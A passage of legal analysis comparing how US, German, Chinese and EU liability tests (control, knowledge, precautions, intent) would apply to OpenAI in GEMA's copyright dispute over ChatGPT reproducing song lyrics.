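GEMA would do best under a test of control. In the United States, the result would depend on whether a judge compared ChatGPT with the cable company's recorder or with video on demand. Video on demand is the better comparison for a famous lyric that many people can get by naming the song. But trial judges in New York must follow *Cartoon Network* rather than Scalia's dissent, which has no binding force. OpenAI could also plead fair use, although a user who asks for a lyric and receives it gets much the same thing as they would from a licensed lyrics website.

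Under *Cox*, OpenAI would almost certainly win, because ChatGPT has so many lawful uses. GEMA could point to the custom agents with the role of "expert in lyrics", which look like a service tailored to lyrics, but GEMA's own lawyers wrote the instructions that gave the agents that role.

If liability depended on knowledge, OpenAI's position would be weakest after GEMA's warning letter. For the earlier period, the Hangzhou court's emphasis on a famous character would help GEMA argue that OpenAI should have expected its chatbot to return a hit like "Atemlos". GEMA would also need evidence that ordinary users had infringed copyright, but many of them could probably rely on the German exception for private copying.

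Under a test of precautions, like the one the EU Court's Advocate General has proposed in *Like Company*, OpenAI's liability would depend on its safeguards. The Guangzhou court's standard is based on what normal prompts produce, and ChatGPT would have failed it in GEMA's chats. Better safeguards might have spared OpenAI damages under the Guangzhou court's approach, but the company would still have had to stop the infringing outputs.

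Only the test of intent clearly favours OpenAI, and an American court would apply it only after deciding that the user had made the copy.
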